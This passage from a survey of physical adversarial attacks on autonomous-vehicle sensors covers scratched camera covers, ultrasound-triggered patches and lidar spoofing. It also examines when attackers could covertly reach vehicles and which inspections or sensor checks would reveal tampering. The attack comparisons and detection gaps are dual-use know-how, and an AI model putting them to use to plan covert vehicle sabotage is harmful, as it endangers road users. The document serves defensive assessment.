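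Random scratches changed the estimates by up to 8%, so ordinary wear may also cause errors, much as ordinary roof cargo did with lidar.

The attack had less effect on three models that detect vehicles and estimate their 3D positions. The largest average shifts were 8% closer and 9% farther. By day, the models also missed 5% to 8% of the vehicles they had previously found. He and colleagues suggest that these models resist the streaks better because they have learned typical vehicle sizes.

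### SLASH on real cameras

For the physical tests, the team mounted two synchronised cameras together, one with a clean cover and one with a scratched cover. They designed the scratches using nuScenes and made them by hand, without adjusting them to the test site, which makes this a demanding test of whether the simulation carries over to real optics. They had no lidar outdoors, so they compared the scratched camera's distance estimates with the clean camera's rather than with the true distance.

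With the target car and cameras stationary, the scratches made the car appear up to 10.7% closer by day and up to 16.9% farther away at night. The effect depended heavily on the angle of the light. When headlights pointed directly at the cameras, the detector missed the car in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car in every frame from both cameras, so that failure was due to glare rather than the scratches.

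In a second test, the car drove towards the stationary cameras. The scratches worked mainly between 15 and 30 metres and were most effective at about 20 metres. In one daytime recording, md4all's estimate rose from roughly 20 metres to 26. The researchers report typical shifts of 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night. They compare these with 2.7 metres for Zhou and colleagues' lens and about 10 metres for two attacks that alter the scene, but note that the studies used different set-ups.

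Two controls support these results. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates differed by no more than about 1.5% by day, and by 3.3% or 5.7% at night, depending on the model. With a scratched cover but the car's lights off, the average difference at night was 0.1% or 1.6%. The scratches therefore had little effect until a light activated them, which makes the attack hard to discover by checking the camera's images in ordinary conditions.

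A second camera did not necessarily help. The team put a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates distance by comparing two views. The camera then reported that a surface 21 metres away was about 2 metres away. An AV that acted on this reading might brake for an obstacle that did not exist. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that redundancy fails if the software combines two views without checking whether one is distorted.

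### Limits of the scratch attack

An attacker who designs scratches for the wrong model may still cause errors, but with less control over them. In a simulation using night-time scenes, scratches designed for DCPI-Depth lowered md4all's distance estimates by 24%, and scratches designed for md4all lowered MonoDepth2's by 19%. Whether the estimates rose or fell depended mainly on the model under attack. Transferred scratches increased DCPI-Depth's estimates and mostly decreased those of the other two models. An attacker who wants an AV to brake too late might therefore cause it to brake too early.

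When the team applied scratches designed for depth models to the three-dimensional detectors, the distance estimates hardly changed, but the detectors missed between 13% and 52% of vehicles. Missing a vehicle could be more serious than misjudging its distance, though again the attacker did not design the scratches to do this.

Physical conditions also limit the attack. If many lights produce streaks at once, they can mask the intended pattern, and the streak's length depends strongly on the distance between the scratch and the camera lens. The tests by He and colleagues did not include cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass is curved and may be farther from the lens, so the results apply to exposed cameras and cameras directly behind a cover. The tests also did not include sensor fusion or a complete driving system. An AV with lidar would have a separate distance measurement, and the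 outcome would depend on which sensor its software prioritized.

The three defences they tried, all with md4all, had limited success:

- **Flare removal** uses software to erase streaks from the image. At night, it reduced the +23.0% shift only to +21.5% or +19.6%, depending on the software. It removed more than half of the daytime effect, but one program also erased real headlights. Processing each frame took about 50 or 170 milliseconds, compared with 15 without the defence.
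- **General image enhancement**, such as noise reduction or contrast adjustment, left a night-time shift of 16% to 23%. One method made the attack in the other direction worse, increasing it from −32% to −38%.
- **Retraining** on images with random scratches barely helped once the team redesigned the scratches for the new model. At night, the shifts were −34% and +20%, compared with −32% and +23% before, while the model's ordinary error rose from 14% to 20%.

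Retraining failed even though a similar method worked well against rooftop objects. This may be because an object on a roof leaves much of the car's shape intact, so the detector can learn to use the rest, whereas a streak alters the evidence a depth model uses to infer distance. He and colleagues conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optical path.

### A device on the car and a patch on the road

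An attacker can also tamper with the AV and place an object elsewhere. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a printed patch that deceives a detector only when the camera image is blurred in a particular way. An ultrasonic transducer, which emits sound too high for people to hear, causes the blur by disturbing the motion sensor that the camera uses to steady its image. The camera then corrects for movement that is not happening.

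The patch determines what error the detector makes, such as missing a real stop sign or detecting one that does not exist, and the sound determines which vehicle makes it. Other AVs can pass the patch without making the error, which reduces the chance that one of them will reveal the patch.

The threat model allows the transducer to be on the surface of the victim AV, on a vehicle following it, or at the roadside. The researchers suggest that someone could leave the device on the AV during maintenance. The roadside equipment, at up to 6 metres, used 500 times as much power as a transducer beside the camera. An attacker can avoid touching the AV, but only by using larger and more noticeable equipment.

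The team tested the attack on closed roads, with a smartphone on the front of a small autonomous vehicle. They report the success rate over the best 150 consecutive frames in each drive, or about five seconds of video:

| Position of the transducer | Hiding a stop sign | Creating a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the AV's camera | 100% | 96.7% |
| On a following vehicle | 96.0% | 86.7% |
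| At the roadside | 93.3% | 91.3% |

The attack needed both the blur and the patch, because blur alone hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of frames and ordinary driving rarely activated the patch. The patches also worked against detectors they were not designed for, with average success rates of 98% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear.

These percentages cover only the most favourable part of each drive, so they cannot be compared with Zolfi and colleagues' 42%, which covers whole videos. The vehicle normally travelled at 5 km/h and never exceeded 15 km/h. At 5 km/h it covers about 7 metres in five seconds, a distance that takes half a second at 50 km/h. The attack relies on image stabilisation, which both tested smartphones had. An AV's camera without it would not respond to the sound in this way. The researchers did not test whether the errors would change how a complete AV drove.

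TPatch requires more from a covert attacker than a sticker or a scratch does. If the transducer is on the AV, the attacker needs access to the vehicle, a place for the patch, and a device that keeps working until the vehicle encounters the patch.

### How the attacks compare

The last column of the table lists the access that the researchers assumed but did not test.

| Study | Persistence | Trigger | Knowledge needed | Access assumed |
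|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: sticker | While the sticker stays on the lens | None | White-box | Access to the camera, with no occasion specified |
| Zolfi and colleagues: translucent patch | While the patch stays on the lens | None | White-box, with some transfer to other detectors | Direct access to the lens, for example through the supply chain |
| Zhou and colleagues: extra lens | While the lens stays in front of the camera | None | Black-box | An AV parked in a public area |
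| Han and colleagues: transparent display | While the device stays in place and has power | A second sensor that recognises the object ahead | A recognition model and the camera's optical behaviour | Attachment of a device in front of the camera |
| He and colleagues: scratches | Until someone replaces the damaged part | A compact bright light | A substitute model and approximate camera details | Unattended access comparable to parking, servicing or inspection |
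| Zhu, Ji and colleagues: patch and ultrasound | While the patch and a working transducer are both in place | Ultrasound that blurs the image | White-box, with some transfer, and a camera of the same model | A site for the patch, plus the AV's surface, a following vehicle or the roadside |

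## What each moment of access allows: before a trip, during a short park, at a traffic light

Kaiser lists three windows in which an attacker could reach someone else's vehicle, but the researchers who proposed them did not measure how long they last or who is nearby. Traffic engineers, motoring researchers and news reporters have published some of this information for other purposes.

### Where each window begins and ends

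The three windows overlap in everyday language. A car left outside an office for eight hours is temporarily parked and also waiting for its next trip. Defining the windows by what the human or software driver is doing makes them easier to compare.

The window before a trip lasts from when the driver finishes a journey and leaves the vehicle out of use until the next journey starts. Examples include a private car parked outside an office or on a driveway overnight, and a robotaxi in its depot.

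During a short park, the driver pulls out of traffic, perhaps to visit a shop or collect someone, and intends to drive on soon. During a stop in traffic, the vehicle stays in its lane while the driver waits for a signal to change or a queue to clear.

The windows also differ in what ends them. A commuter leaves at a fairly regular time, but a shopper may return at any moment. At a junction, the signal controller ends the window, so traffic engineering gives a reasonable idea of its length.

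### How long a red light lasts

NACTO's *Signal Cycle Lengths*, guidance from an association of North American city transport agencies, recommends signal cycles of 60 to 90 seconds in urban areas, measured from the start of one green light to the start of the next. In its example of a 60-second cycle, the major street gets 36 seconds and the side street 24. The light is therefore red for about 36 seconds on the side street and about 24 seconds on the major street.

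NACTO contrasts this with a layout that gives the major street 96 seconds and the side streets 24, so a car on a side street could wait about 96 seconds. The Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) describes cycles of no more than 120 seconds as preferable for ordinary four-way junctions, though larger junctions may need longer ones.

Signal timings in actual cities fall in or near this range. A city engineer told CBS News that most signals in Minneapolis run on a 100-second cycle. According to the City of Las Vegas' *Traffic Signal Timing*, the city's six-lane roads typically need at least 120 seconds. In the Los Angeles Times' 1994 article *In Setting the Timing of Traffic Signals, It's Every City for Itself*, an official in Irvine, California, said the city's longest red light should last 114 seconds and called a wait that long extremely rare.

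Most cars wait for less than the full red light because they arrive partway through it. Suppose that cars arrive evenly throughout a cycle of *C* seconds, in which the light is red for *R* seconds. The chance that a car will face at least *t* more seconds of red when it arrives is

(*R* − *t*) / *C*

for any *t* up to *R*. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor He and colleagues report how long their tampering took, so take 30 seconds purely as an illustration. On the side street with the 60-second cycle, 10% of cars would wait that long. With the 120-second cycle, 55% would. On the major street, where the red light lasts about 24 seconds in both examples, no car would.

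These figures are rough because coordinated signals make cars arrive in groups. A car further back in the queue also stays a little longer. The Federal Highway Administration's worked example allows 2 seconds for the queue to start and 2 seconds per vehicle, so a car with four others in front of it would move off about 10 seconds after the light turned green. But a car in the middle of a queue has another driver directly behind it, looking at its rear, where the TileMask panels go.

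### How long vehicles stand parked

*Standing still* (2021), an analysis by the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, found that the average car or van in England is driven only 4% of the time, or about one hour a day. It is parked at home 73% of the time (about seventeen and a half hours a day) and parked elsewhere 23% of the time (about five and a half hours).

An attacker who needs ten minutes or an hour has far more opportunity before a trip than at a junction. How exposed a parked car is depends on where it stands. The RAC Foundation estimates that 65% of British households have, or could have, off-street parking for at least one vehicle, but only 44% of London households do. A stranger can still walk onto an open driveway, but has less excuse for bending over a car there than on the street.

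The averages are much less informative about short parks because the 23% combines five-minute errands with whole working days, which belong to the window before a trip.

A robotaxi stops at many more lights and kerbs than a private car does, but spends less time standing unattended. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, so each averages about 1,000 miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 to 20 miles an hour, each car moves for 7 to 10 hours a day.

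An out-of-service robotaxi is often on company property. In spring 2026, a Waymo drove away from San Jose's airport with a passenger's suitcase still in the trunk. Jacobs reports in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage* that customer support said the car was already on its way to a depot, and that the company located the suitcase at one of its facilities later that day. Staff can therefore look at a car between jobs, but a small scratch on a camera cover is much harder to find than a suitcase, and Jacobs does not describe any routine check of the sensors.

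### The windows compared

The table applies the definitions to an ordinary car, and to a robotaxi where the answer differs. Apart from the signal timings and parking figures above, the entries are judgements about typical conditions.

| | Before a trip | Short park | Stop in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often hours | Usually minutes, ending when the driver returns; a robotaxi may leave at any moment | Seconds, and rarely more than two minutes |
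| People in or near the vehicle | Usually nobody aboard; neighbours or depot staff may be near | Perhaps a waiting passenger; passers-by | A driver or rider, unless a robotaxi is empty; other drivers and pedestrians |
| Cameras recording | Depends on the car and on the cameras at the home, car park or depot | Depends on the car; a robotaxi in service normally has cameras running | Perhaps a dashboard camera; a robotaxi is using its cameras to drive |
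| Inspection before driving | The driver walks up to the car; depot staff can check a robotaxi | The driver may see only one side; a robotaxi's next rider may see it but has no duty to check | None |
| How long the object must stay in place | Through all the driving before the carrier meets a victim AV | Through the rest of the journey, or until that meeting | Possibly only seconds, if a victim AV is already close behind |

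The last row partly offsets the advantage of having hours to work. An object attached to an ordinary car on a driveway has no effect until an AV comes up behind it, which may never happen on most journeys. Until then, the object has to survive wind, rain and vibration, and the driver could notice it at every stop. At a junction, an AV may already be waiting behind the vehicle, but its cameras would then be pointing at the person attaching the object.

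Tampering with the AV's own sensors involves no wait for a victim AV, so for those attacks the inspection row matters most.

### Between riders

A robotaxi standing at the kerb just after dropping off a rider counts as briefly parked, but nobody who knows what it looked like earlier will return to it. Remote staff can partly make up for this.

In March 2024, a man openly got into a Waymo in Los Angeles after it had dropped off a passenger, sat in the driver's seat and tried to put the car into drive. The car did not move, and the LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024) says that he could not operate the controls. A Waymo representative told him through the car's communication system to get out and, when he stayed, called the police, who arrested him.

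In December 2025, a woman in Los Angeles ordered a Waymo for her daughter, and it arrived with a man in the trunk. KABC's *Woman finds stranger in Waymo trunk during ride in LA* (2025) reports that he had apparently climbed in after an earlier rider left the trunk open, but CBS News' *Woman in Los Angeles found man inside Waymo trunk before ride* reported that it was still unclear how he got in. Police briefly detained him but told a local station that no crime had been committed, according to KTVU's *Los Angeles woman finds man hiding in trunk of self-driving Waymo*.

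Whether this was covert depends on what the man intended. He complained on video that the car would not let him out, which suggests he was not carrying out a plan. Still, the car drove to its next pick-up with an unauthorised person aboard, and it was the rider who discovered him. Waymo called the incident unacceptable and said it was making changes.

This is the closest documented event to covert access, but it is a poor match for the attacks in the research. The man got in through an open trunk, while someone putting an object over a camera or on the bodywork has to work outside the car, where its cameras may record them.

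### The passenger as attacker

A rider has permission to be in the car, so reaching the cabin takes no stealth. Waymo has intervened when riders' behaviour looked plainly dangerous. In July 2026, its staff saw two riders on the interior camera who seemed to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window. They were 15-year-olds with a water gun. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026) reports that the operator told them the car had a fault and was disabled, and that police then surrounded it.

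In September 2026, Waymo pulled a car over in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. and alerted emergency services after detecting that its riders had a firearm. Police found a loaded assault-style rifle (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'*, 2026).

An object left behind quietly may be harder to catch. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Excuse for Being Late Just Dropped*, reports a San Francisco rider's claim that he found a loaded pistol on the back seat of his Waymo. The company had not responded when she wrote. If the rider is right, any checks between riders missed the pistol. This would not be very surprising, because under Waymo's published policy, which Fox 11 Los Angeles quotes, support staff view live video during a trip only occasionally, in urgent circumstances.

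The attacks described so far require an object on the bodywork or in front of a sensor, so leaving something on a seat would not work. A malicious rider would have to attach the object while getting in or out, which counts as a short park. The rider has a better reason than a stranger to be standing next to the car, but has booked it through an account the company can trace.

### The depot worker and the attacker's own car

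Before a trip, a depot worker has the best opportunity to attach an object. The job may involve touching sensors, with proper tools and plenty of time, so colleagues have no reason to find this odd. If the same worker also inspects the car, the inspection offers no protection. An operator can reduce this risk by recording who works on each vehicle and having someone else check the sensors before it leaves. The supply-chain access that Zolfi and colleagues assumed for their lens patch raises the same problem, because the operator already trusts the person who tampers with the part.

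An attacker who owns the carrier vehicle is not limited to these windows of access. Other road users may still notice something strange about the car, but its driver will not report it.

A security assessment therefore cannot dismiss TileMask by showing that covert attachment is impractical. Attackers would then struggle to use people's own cars against them, but an AV would still need to detect a car whose owner had deliberately made it hard to detect.

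### What people have done to stopped driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel found that it could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The group did this dozens of times over a few months to protest the use of San Francisco as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people who run into a busy street, place a cone on a car, check that it is empty and leave on electric bicycles. The car's side lights flash orange, and it does not move.

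The activists hid their identities, but they acted in public and wanted people to see what they did. Removing a cone takes no skill, but KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that disabled cars were stuck until a technician arrived to reset them. Someone from the company would therefore have been next to the car before it drove again.

Neither Waymo nor Cruise, the other company whose cars the group disabled, explained to reporters why a cone had this effect. The software may have stopped because it correctly detected an object directly in front of the sensors. Ziwen Wan, who led the study of planners that stop for harmless boxes, suggested in the same report that developers have made their software extremely cautious because a safety violation would be so serious. He based this on open-source software, not on either company's cars.

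That caution limits what we can learn about covert attacks from the cone protests. The activists wanted the car to stop, and it did, but an attacker using TileMask or a scratched lens needs it to keep driving normally.

Later incidents were more destructive, and several involved the sensors. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with a series of attacks on Waymo cars. The complaint, summarised in CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, alleges that he threw himself onto the hood of one car and placed a cone on its sensors, damaged the top sensor of another, and stamped on the windscreen of a third while a passenger was inside. Police arrested another man after he climbed onto a Waymo in the middle of a Los Angeles junction in July 2026 and pulled pieces off its lidar. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police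 say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) describes video of other cars driving around the stationary vehicle.

These attacks show that people can physically reach a robotaxi's most important sensors on a public street. But all of them were overt and caused damage that an operator can hardly miss. A covert attacker has to leave the sensor working well enough for the car to stay in service.

Another overt attack involved a car that had reportedly stopped at a red light. At about 4 a.m. one Saturday in January 2025, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo in Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025), the crowd tore off a door, smashed the windows and flattened at least one tyre, and police made no arrests.

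Damage on that scale probably took longer than a red light lasts. A human driver might try to escape when the signal turns green, but a driverless car may stay put if people surround it. In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco with a rider in the front passenger seat. According to the rider's account in SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), for about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, while the attackers broke the windscreen. The signal timings above therefore do not reliably limit how long an attacker has with a robotaxi. Standing in front of the car may give an attacker more time, although it also makes the car's behaviour look abnormal to its operator.

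Changing the outside of a car does not always take much force. One evening in September 2024, groups spray-painted three Waymos in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024) describes a video of one incident, in which a group paints a car while a passenger sits inside. Members of the group filmed the attacks. Waymo filed a police report the same day, so the paint did not go unnoticed for long.

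Recording an attacker does not always prevent the next attack. Between September and December 2026, a man in Denver blocked Waymos with his car and traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator told police of about 30 recorded incidents involving the same suspect. Stumpf says that police had photographs and video of him and had identified his car, but prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime because the eggs caused no damage. Waymo took the affected cars out of service for cleaning, so here too a visible attack led to someone handling the car before it carried more riders.

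Nobody in these incidents is known to have secretly attached an object that changed how an AV perceived the road. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because reporters hear about attacks that somebody filmed or that left obvious damage, while a small scratch or sticker might go unnoticed even if it worked. The incidents show that strangers can touch stopped AVs, sometimes for minutes, but it remains unclear whether they could do so without being recorded or prompting the operator to look at the car.

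### Attacking a waiting car without touching it

An attacker can target an AV from a distance while it waits at a red light. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which someone uses a laser to add false points to the AV's lidar data, so its software detects a nonexistent car 5 to 10 metres ahead. When the light turns green, the AV stays put and blocks the traffic behind it.

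A stop helps this attacker too, because a stationary vehicle is easier to aim at than a moving one. But no one has to approach the car, and the attack leaves nothing on it for a later inspection to find.

The false car needs to appear only briefly to affect the AV. Xiao and colleagues explain that a typical tracker, working at 30 frames a second, accepts a new object after detecting it in 6 consecutive frames, or 0.2 seconds. It drops an existing object only after failing to match it for 60 frames, or 2 seconds. These settings let the tracker keep following an object when detection briefly fails, but they also make it easier to create a false car than to erase a real one.

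Xiao and colleagues still assume a capable attacker, who has white-box knowledge of the lidar detector and can add up to 200 points to each scan. A real car at such short range normally returns many more echoes, so 200 points are too few to imitate one properly. Their defence therefore checks whether each part of a detected car has a plausible number of points for its distance. In most of their tests it removed at least 70% of the false cars, compared with less than 30% for the best earlier defence.

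Cao and colleagues describe a laser attack that could hold a car at a traffic light and cause a traffic jam. Their junction simulation makes this plausible, but a protester can get a similar result by putting a cone on the hood, with no knowledge of the detector. Autonomous cars can also block traffic without an attacker, as on 4 July 2026, when SFist reported that Waymo cars had stalled in San Francisco's holiday traffic and blocked key streets. An operator whose car sits through a green light would have good reason to check for congestion, a software fault or a person in front of the car before suspecting a laser.

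## What it takes for an object to go unnoticed, and what would reveal it

A covert attacker, unlike a vandal, needs to go unnoticed, and researchers often describe attached objects as stealthy. That word can mean four different things:

- Nobody sees the attacker attach the object.
- Nobody who looks at the object afterwards recognises that it is out of place.
- The AV's software raises no alarm.
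- Investigators find no trace of the object after a crash.

Evidence that an attack goes unnoticed in one way does not show that it goes unnoticed in others. A cargo bag on a roof may look ordinary all day even though several people watched a stranger put it there. A laser leaves nothing for investigators to find, but it may trigger an alarm at once.

Attackers also need different kinds of stealth. A fraudster who owns the carrier vehicle can attach an object in a garage, but needs investigators to miss it later. Someone trying to discredit an AV company also needs investigators to miss the object, because a metal panel found at the scene would explain why the AV failed. An attacker who wants to injure a particular driver has to reach that driver's car unseen, but may care less about what investigators find.

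### Two claims of stealth

Zhu and colleagues describe their TileMask panels as easy to conceal. Their poster disguises the panels without spoiling the attack, but that doesn't show that a driver would accept a new pizza sign on the back of their own car. The poster also doesn't hide the person attaching it. The road tests leave open whether software would raise an alarm. RODNet usually missed the car, but it is only a detector and has no separate check that could have reported something suspicious.

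The second claim, about lidar, is that many attacks use common objects, such as cargo bags and road signs, which are difficult to notice in practice (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*). The paper later uses almost the same words about a different problem, which is finding the object's laser points in a cloud that includes everything around the vehicle. A passer-by could overlook a bag on a roof because it is a common object, and a search of the point cloud could miss it because its points are mixed in with all the others.

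A common object can also attract attention because of where it is. One attack they discuss hides a car by hovering two commercial drones beside it, which people would probably notice on most streets. Their threat model allows the attacker to use any car on the road or park one of their own, but they do not explain how the attacker would get the objects onto a stranger's car.

Neither team reports testing whether people notice the objects, and there is no known user study of attached adversarial objects. Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit drivers who agree in advance to an unspecified change to their car, attach a covered panel while they are away, and count how many mention it before driving off. A second group with unaltered cars would show how often people report changes that nobody made. The TileMask team may have a suitable site, since the University at Buffalo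 (2024) reports that its members had been testing an AV on the university's North Campus for three years.

### A tracker under a parked Jeep

People have covertly attached other things to parked cars. The best-documented case is probably *United States v. Jones*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2012. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones of trafficking drugs. In 2005, while the Jeep he drove was in a public car park in Maryland, they attached a GPS tracker to its underside. They tracked the Jeep for 28 days and changed the tracker's battery once, in a different public car park. The Court held that attaching the tracker and using it to monitor the Jeep was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

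The case shows that people can attach a device to someone else's car in a public place and return to service it, while the driver apparently suspects nothing for four weeks. This is relevant to an adversarial object that might have to stay on a car for a long time before an AV comes up behind it. But it is a single case, and it involved police officers experienced in surveillance. The car was parked on both visits, so the case provides no evidence about stops in traffic.

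The larger difference is where the object goes. A tracker can work out of sight under the car because it needs only radio signals, but an adversarial object has to be exposed to a sensor. TileMask panels must face the radar of the vehicle behind, a sticker must be in front of the camera, and a rooftop object must be where the lidar's beams will hit it. Even a disguised object is therefore in plain view. This makes *Jones* fairly good evidence about getting to a parked car unseen, but poor evidence about whether the driver would overlook an adversarial object afterwards.

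### Inspection before a trip

The simplest way to find an attached object is to look at the vehicle before it moves. The driver of an ordinary car could find a TileMask panel by walking around the car once.

Staff at a robotaxi depot can check more systematically by photographing each sensor in the same place and under the same lights every time and comparing the picture with an earlier one. They can also park the car in front of a printed test pattern and have software check whether each camera's image is as sharp, bright and large as it should be. The size check matters for detecting an extra lens like the kind Zhou and colleagues used, since a clean lens could leave the image sharp but slightly smaller.

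The scratches in the SLASH attack need a different test, because they resemble ordinary wear and barely affect the image until a bright light shines through them. Staff would have to shine a compact lamp at each camera and look for streaks. They would not need to decide whether a scratch was deliberate, because a cover that produces long streaks is worth replacing either way.

Depot inspections work best against tampering that happens before a trip. They can also find an object that someone attached at a kerb or a traffic light, but only once the car returns. If a robotaxi works for 12 hours between inspections and someone attaches an object at a random moment, the car will carry it for six hours on average before the next inspection. There seems to be no measured detection rate for these inspections, so an assessor cannot assume that a depot would find every sticker or scratch.

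### Cameras that record people near the car

Some cars keep their exterior cameras running while parked. When software detects a person or movement close to the car, it saves a clip or sends an alert to the owner's phone. An alert might interrupt the attacker, but a clip helps only if somebody watches it before the next trip.

On a busy pavement, many people pass within reach of a parked car every hour. If the software alerts the owner to all of them, the owner will soon ignore the alerts. But if it waits for someone to linger or touch the car, it may miss a quick attacker. Exterior cameras point outwards, so they are more likely to film the person than the object. A clip may be most useful for telling the owner or operator which side of the car to inspect.

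These cameras can cover all three access windows if they are on and have a view of the right place. At a traffic light, an AV waiting behind the carrier may also record someone attaching an object to the carrier's rear. The AV's software would probably treat that person as a pedestrian to avoid, and nobody would review the recording unless something else raised concern.

### Checks for dirty or blocked sensors

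Dirt is a routine problem for AVs, so their software may check whether a sensor has a clear view. In a camera image, a patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves is a sign of an obstruction, and so is a patch without sharp edges. A lidar can detect dirt on its own window because light reflected from the dirt returns much earlier than light from the road.

Li and colleagues' model of a lens sticker helps explain which attacks such a check might catch. A dot with opacity *α* reduces the contrast of the scene behind it to (1 − *α*) of its normal value. At an opacity of 0.9, only 10% of the contrast remains, and the dot should be as easy to detect as mud. At 0.2, 80% remains, and software sensitive enough to report that loss might also report fog, low sun or a few raindrops, which would take the AV out of service too often.

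The plain coloured films that Zolfi and colleagues tried tint the whole image, so comparing it with a neighbouring camera's image would reveal them. The scratches used in SLASH are harder to detect unless a bright light is shining through them.

Blockage detection checks the AV's own sensors as it drives, so it can reveal tampering done in any of the three access windows. It cannot reveal an object on another vehicle, because the AV's sensors are still clean and working normally when, for example, its radar fails to detect a car carrying TileMask panels.

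### Comparing one sensor with another

An AV can also look for disagreement between its sensors. Suppose that lidar software draws a box around a car. The system can project this box onto the camera image and measure how well it overlaps with the camera's own box, dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. In their review of 48 attack studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) write the usual rule for matching the two as

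IoU(Proj(*b*_L), *b*_C) > *τ*

where *b*_L is the lidar's box, Proj projects it onto the image, *b*_C is the camera's box, IoU is the overlap and *τ* is a threshold. If an object hides the car from lidar alone, the camera's box has no partner. The system could record the mismatch and slow down. Some fusion networks combine the sensor data before detecting anything, so they have no separate boxes to compare unless developers add single-sensor detectors as a check.

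Comparing two cameras can also reveal a problem with one of them. In He and colleagues' night-time tests, the largest shift that scratches caused for a stationary car was about three times the largest difference between two clean cameras. An alarm threshold between these values would catch the largest shifts but miss smaller ones.

Sensors often disagree for reasons other than an attack, such as glare or rain. The AV must therefore wait until a mismatch has lasted long enough to be worth acting on, while still leaving itself room to brake. Khan and colleagues report that the field lacks defences that take consistency between sensors into account.

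Comparing sensors cannot reveal an attack that fools all of them in the same way. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from a test AV that combined lidar, camera and radar.

Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* that if an attacker exactly reproduces the measurement a real event would cause, no software that has only this measurement can detect the deception. They used a programmable reflector to imitate the effect of human movement on Wi-Fi signals indoors, but their imitations were imperfect. In one test, a classifier assigned them to the intended activity 58% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

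TileMask panels and rooftop objects exploit a weakness in the detection network rather than relying on such a complete imitation. Many of the real car's echoes remain in the data, and a defence can look for them.

### Detecting the object in lidar data

The 2024 defence by Zhang and colleagues relies on the fact that a car hidden from a lidar detector still reflects laser light. The software removes the road surface from the point cloud and groups the remaining points directly ahead of the AV. If it finds a cluster in the road but the detector reports no object, it treats the cluster as suspicious and slows the AV.

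It then tries to work out which points are confusing the detector. It places three boxes within the cluster, deletes the points inside them and runs the detector again. If the detector now finds a car, the deleted points probably came from an adversarial object. Trying boxes at random would take too long, so the software learns from each attempt by maximising a reward:

*R* = *C* + *αI* − *βV*

*C* is the detector's confidence that it has found a car. *I* measures how far the boxes overlap with regions whose removal helped in earlier attempts. *V* is the boxes' total volume, which the software keeps small so that it does not delete the car as well. The constants *α* and *β* weight the last two terms. When a set of boxes works, the software applies it to the next three frames and confirms an attack if the car appears in at least two of them.

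On recorded driving data, the defence found the hidden car in 81% to 97% of attacked frames, depending on the attack and the distance. Tu and colleagues' rooftop object was the hardest to counter, at 81% to 86%. For the road tests, the team parked a Ford sedan and hid it with foil-wrapped paper balls, cardboard, an exercise ball or a cargo bag. Detection rates in three settings ranged from 81% to 89%, and a passing vehicle made little difference.

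The main weakness is speed, because the search took between 2.5 and 3.7 seconds per frame on the road. In 3.5 seconds, an AV covers about 49 metres at a steady 50 km/h and about 97 metres at 100 km/h. The team's lidar detected vehicles reliably only up to 70 or 80 metres away. Slowing down gives the AV more time, but the researchers calculated the remaining distance on the road only for speeds up to 24 km/h. At that speed, the AV would have had 25 to 31 metres left after confirming the attack.

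The evidence on false alarms is thin. The team simulated one roadside billboard and checked 30 frames, and the defence did not produce a false car in any of them. Even if those frames had been independent, a defence with a false-alarm rate of almost 10% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no errors in 30 frames. The billboard did trigger the search, and the defence slows the AV whenever a search begins, so harmless objects could cause slowdowns that do not count as false alarms.

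A year later, the same team addressed the speed problem in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network to estimate the car's surface from the suspicious cluster, and the software then deletes points too far from that surface. This takes less than 0.06 seconds per frame, including the detector's running time, or about 0.1 seconds on a small computer that could fit in a vehicle.

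The newer defence found the hidden car in 88% to 95% of attacked frames at distances of 10 to 50 metres. When the team ran the 2024 defence on the same frames, it found the car in 75% to 88%. The newer defence also found 87% to 92% of the cars hidden by attacks it had not trained on. When trained only on random clusters of points, it found 72% to 90%, with the lowest rate at long range.

Zhang and colleagues also tested false alarms more thoroughly, although again only in simulation. The defence never misclassified a traffic drum as a vehicle, but it misclassified a barricade in 1.1% of frames, a billboard in 1.3% and a bus shelter in 2.1%. At ten lidar scans per second, a 2.1% rate would produce about one false vehicle detection for every five seconds that the AV faced a bus shelter. A tracker would discard most of these if they were isolated, but they may well occur in consecutive frames.

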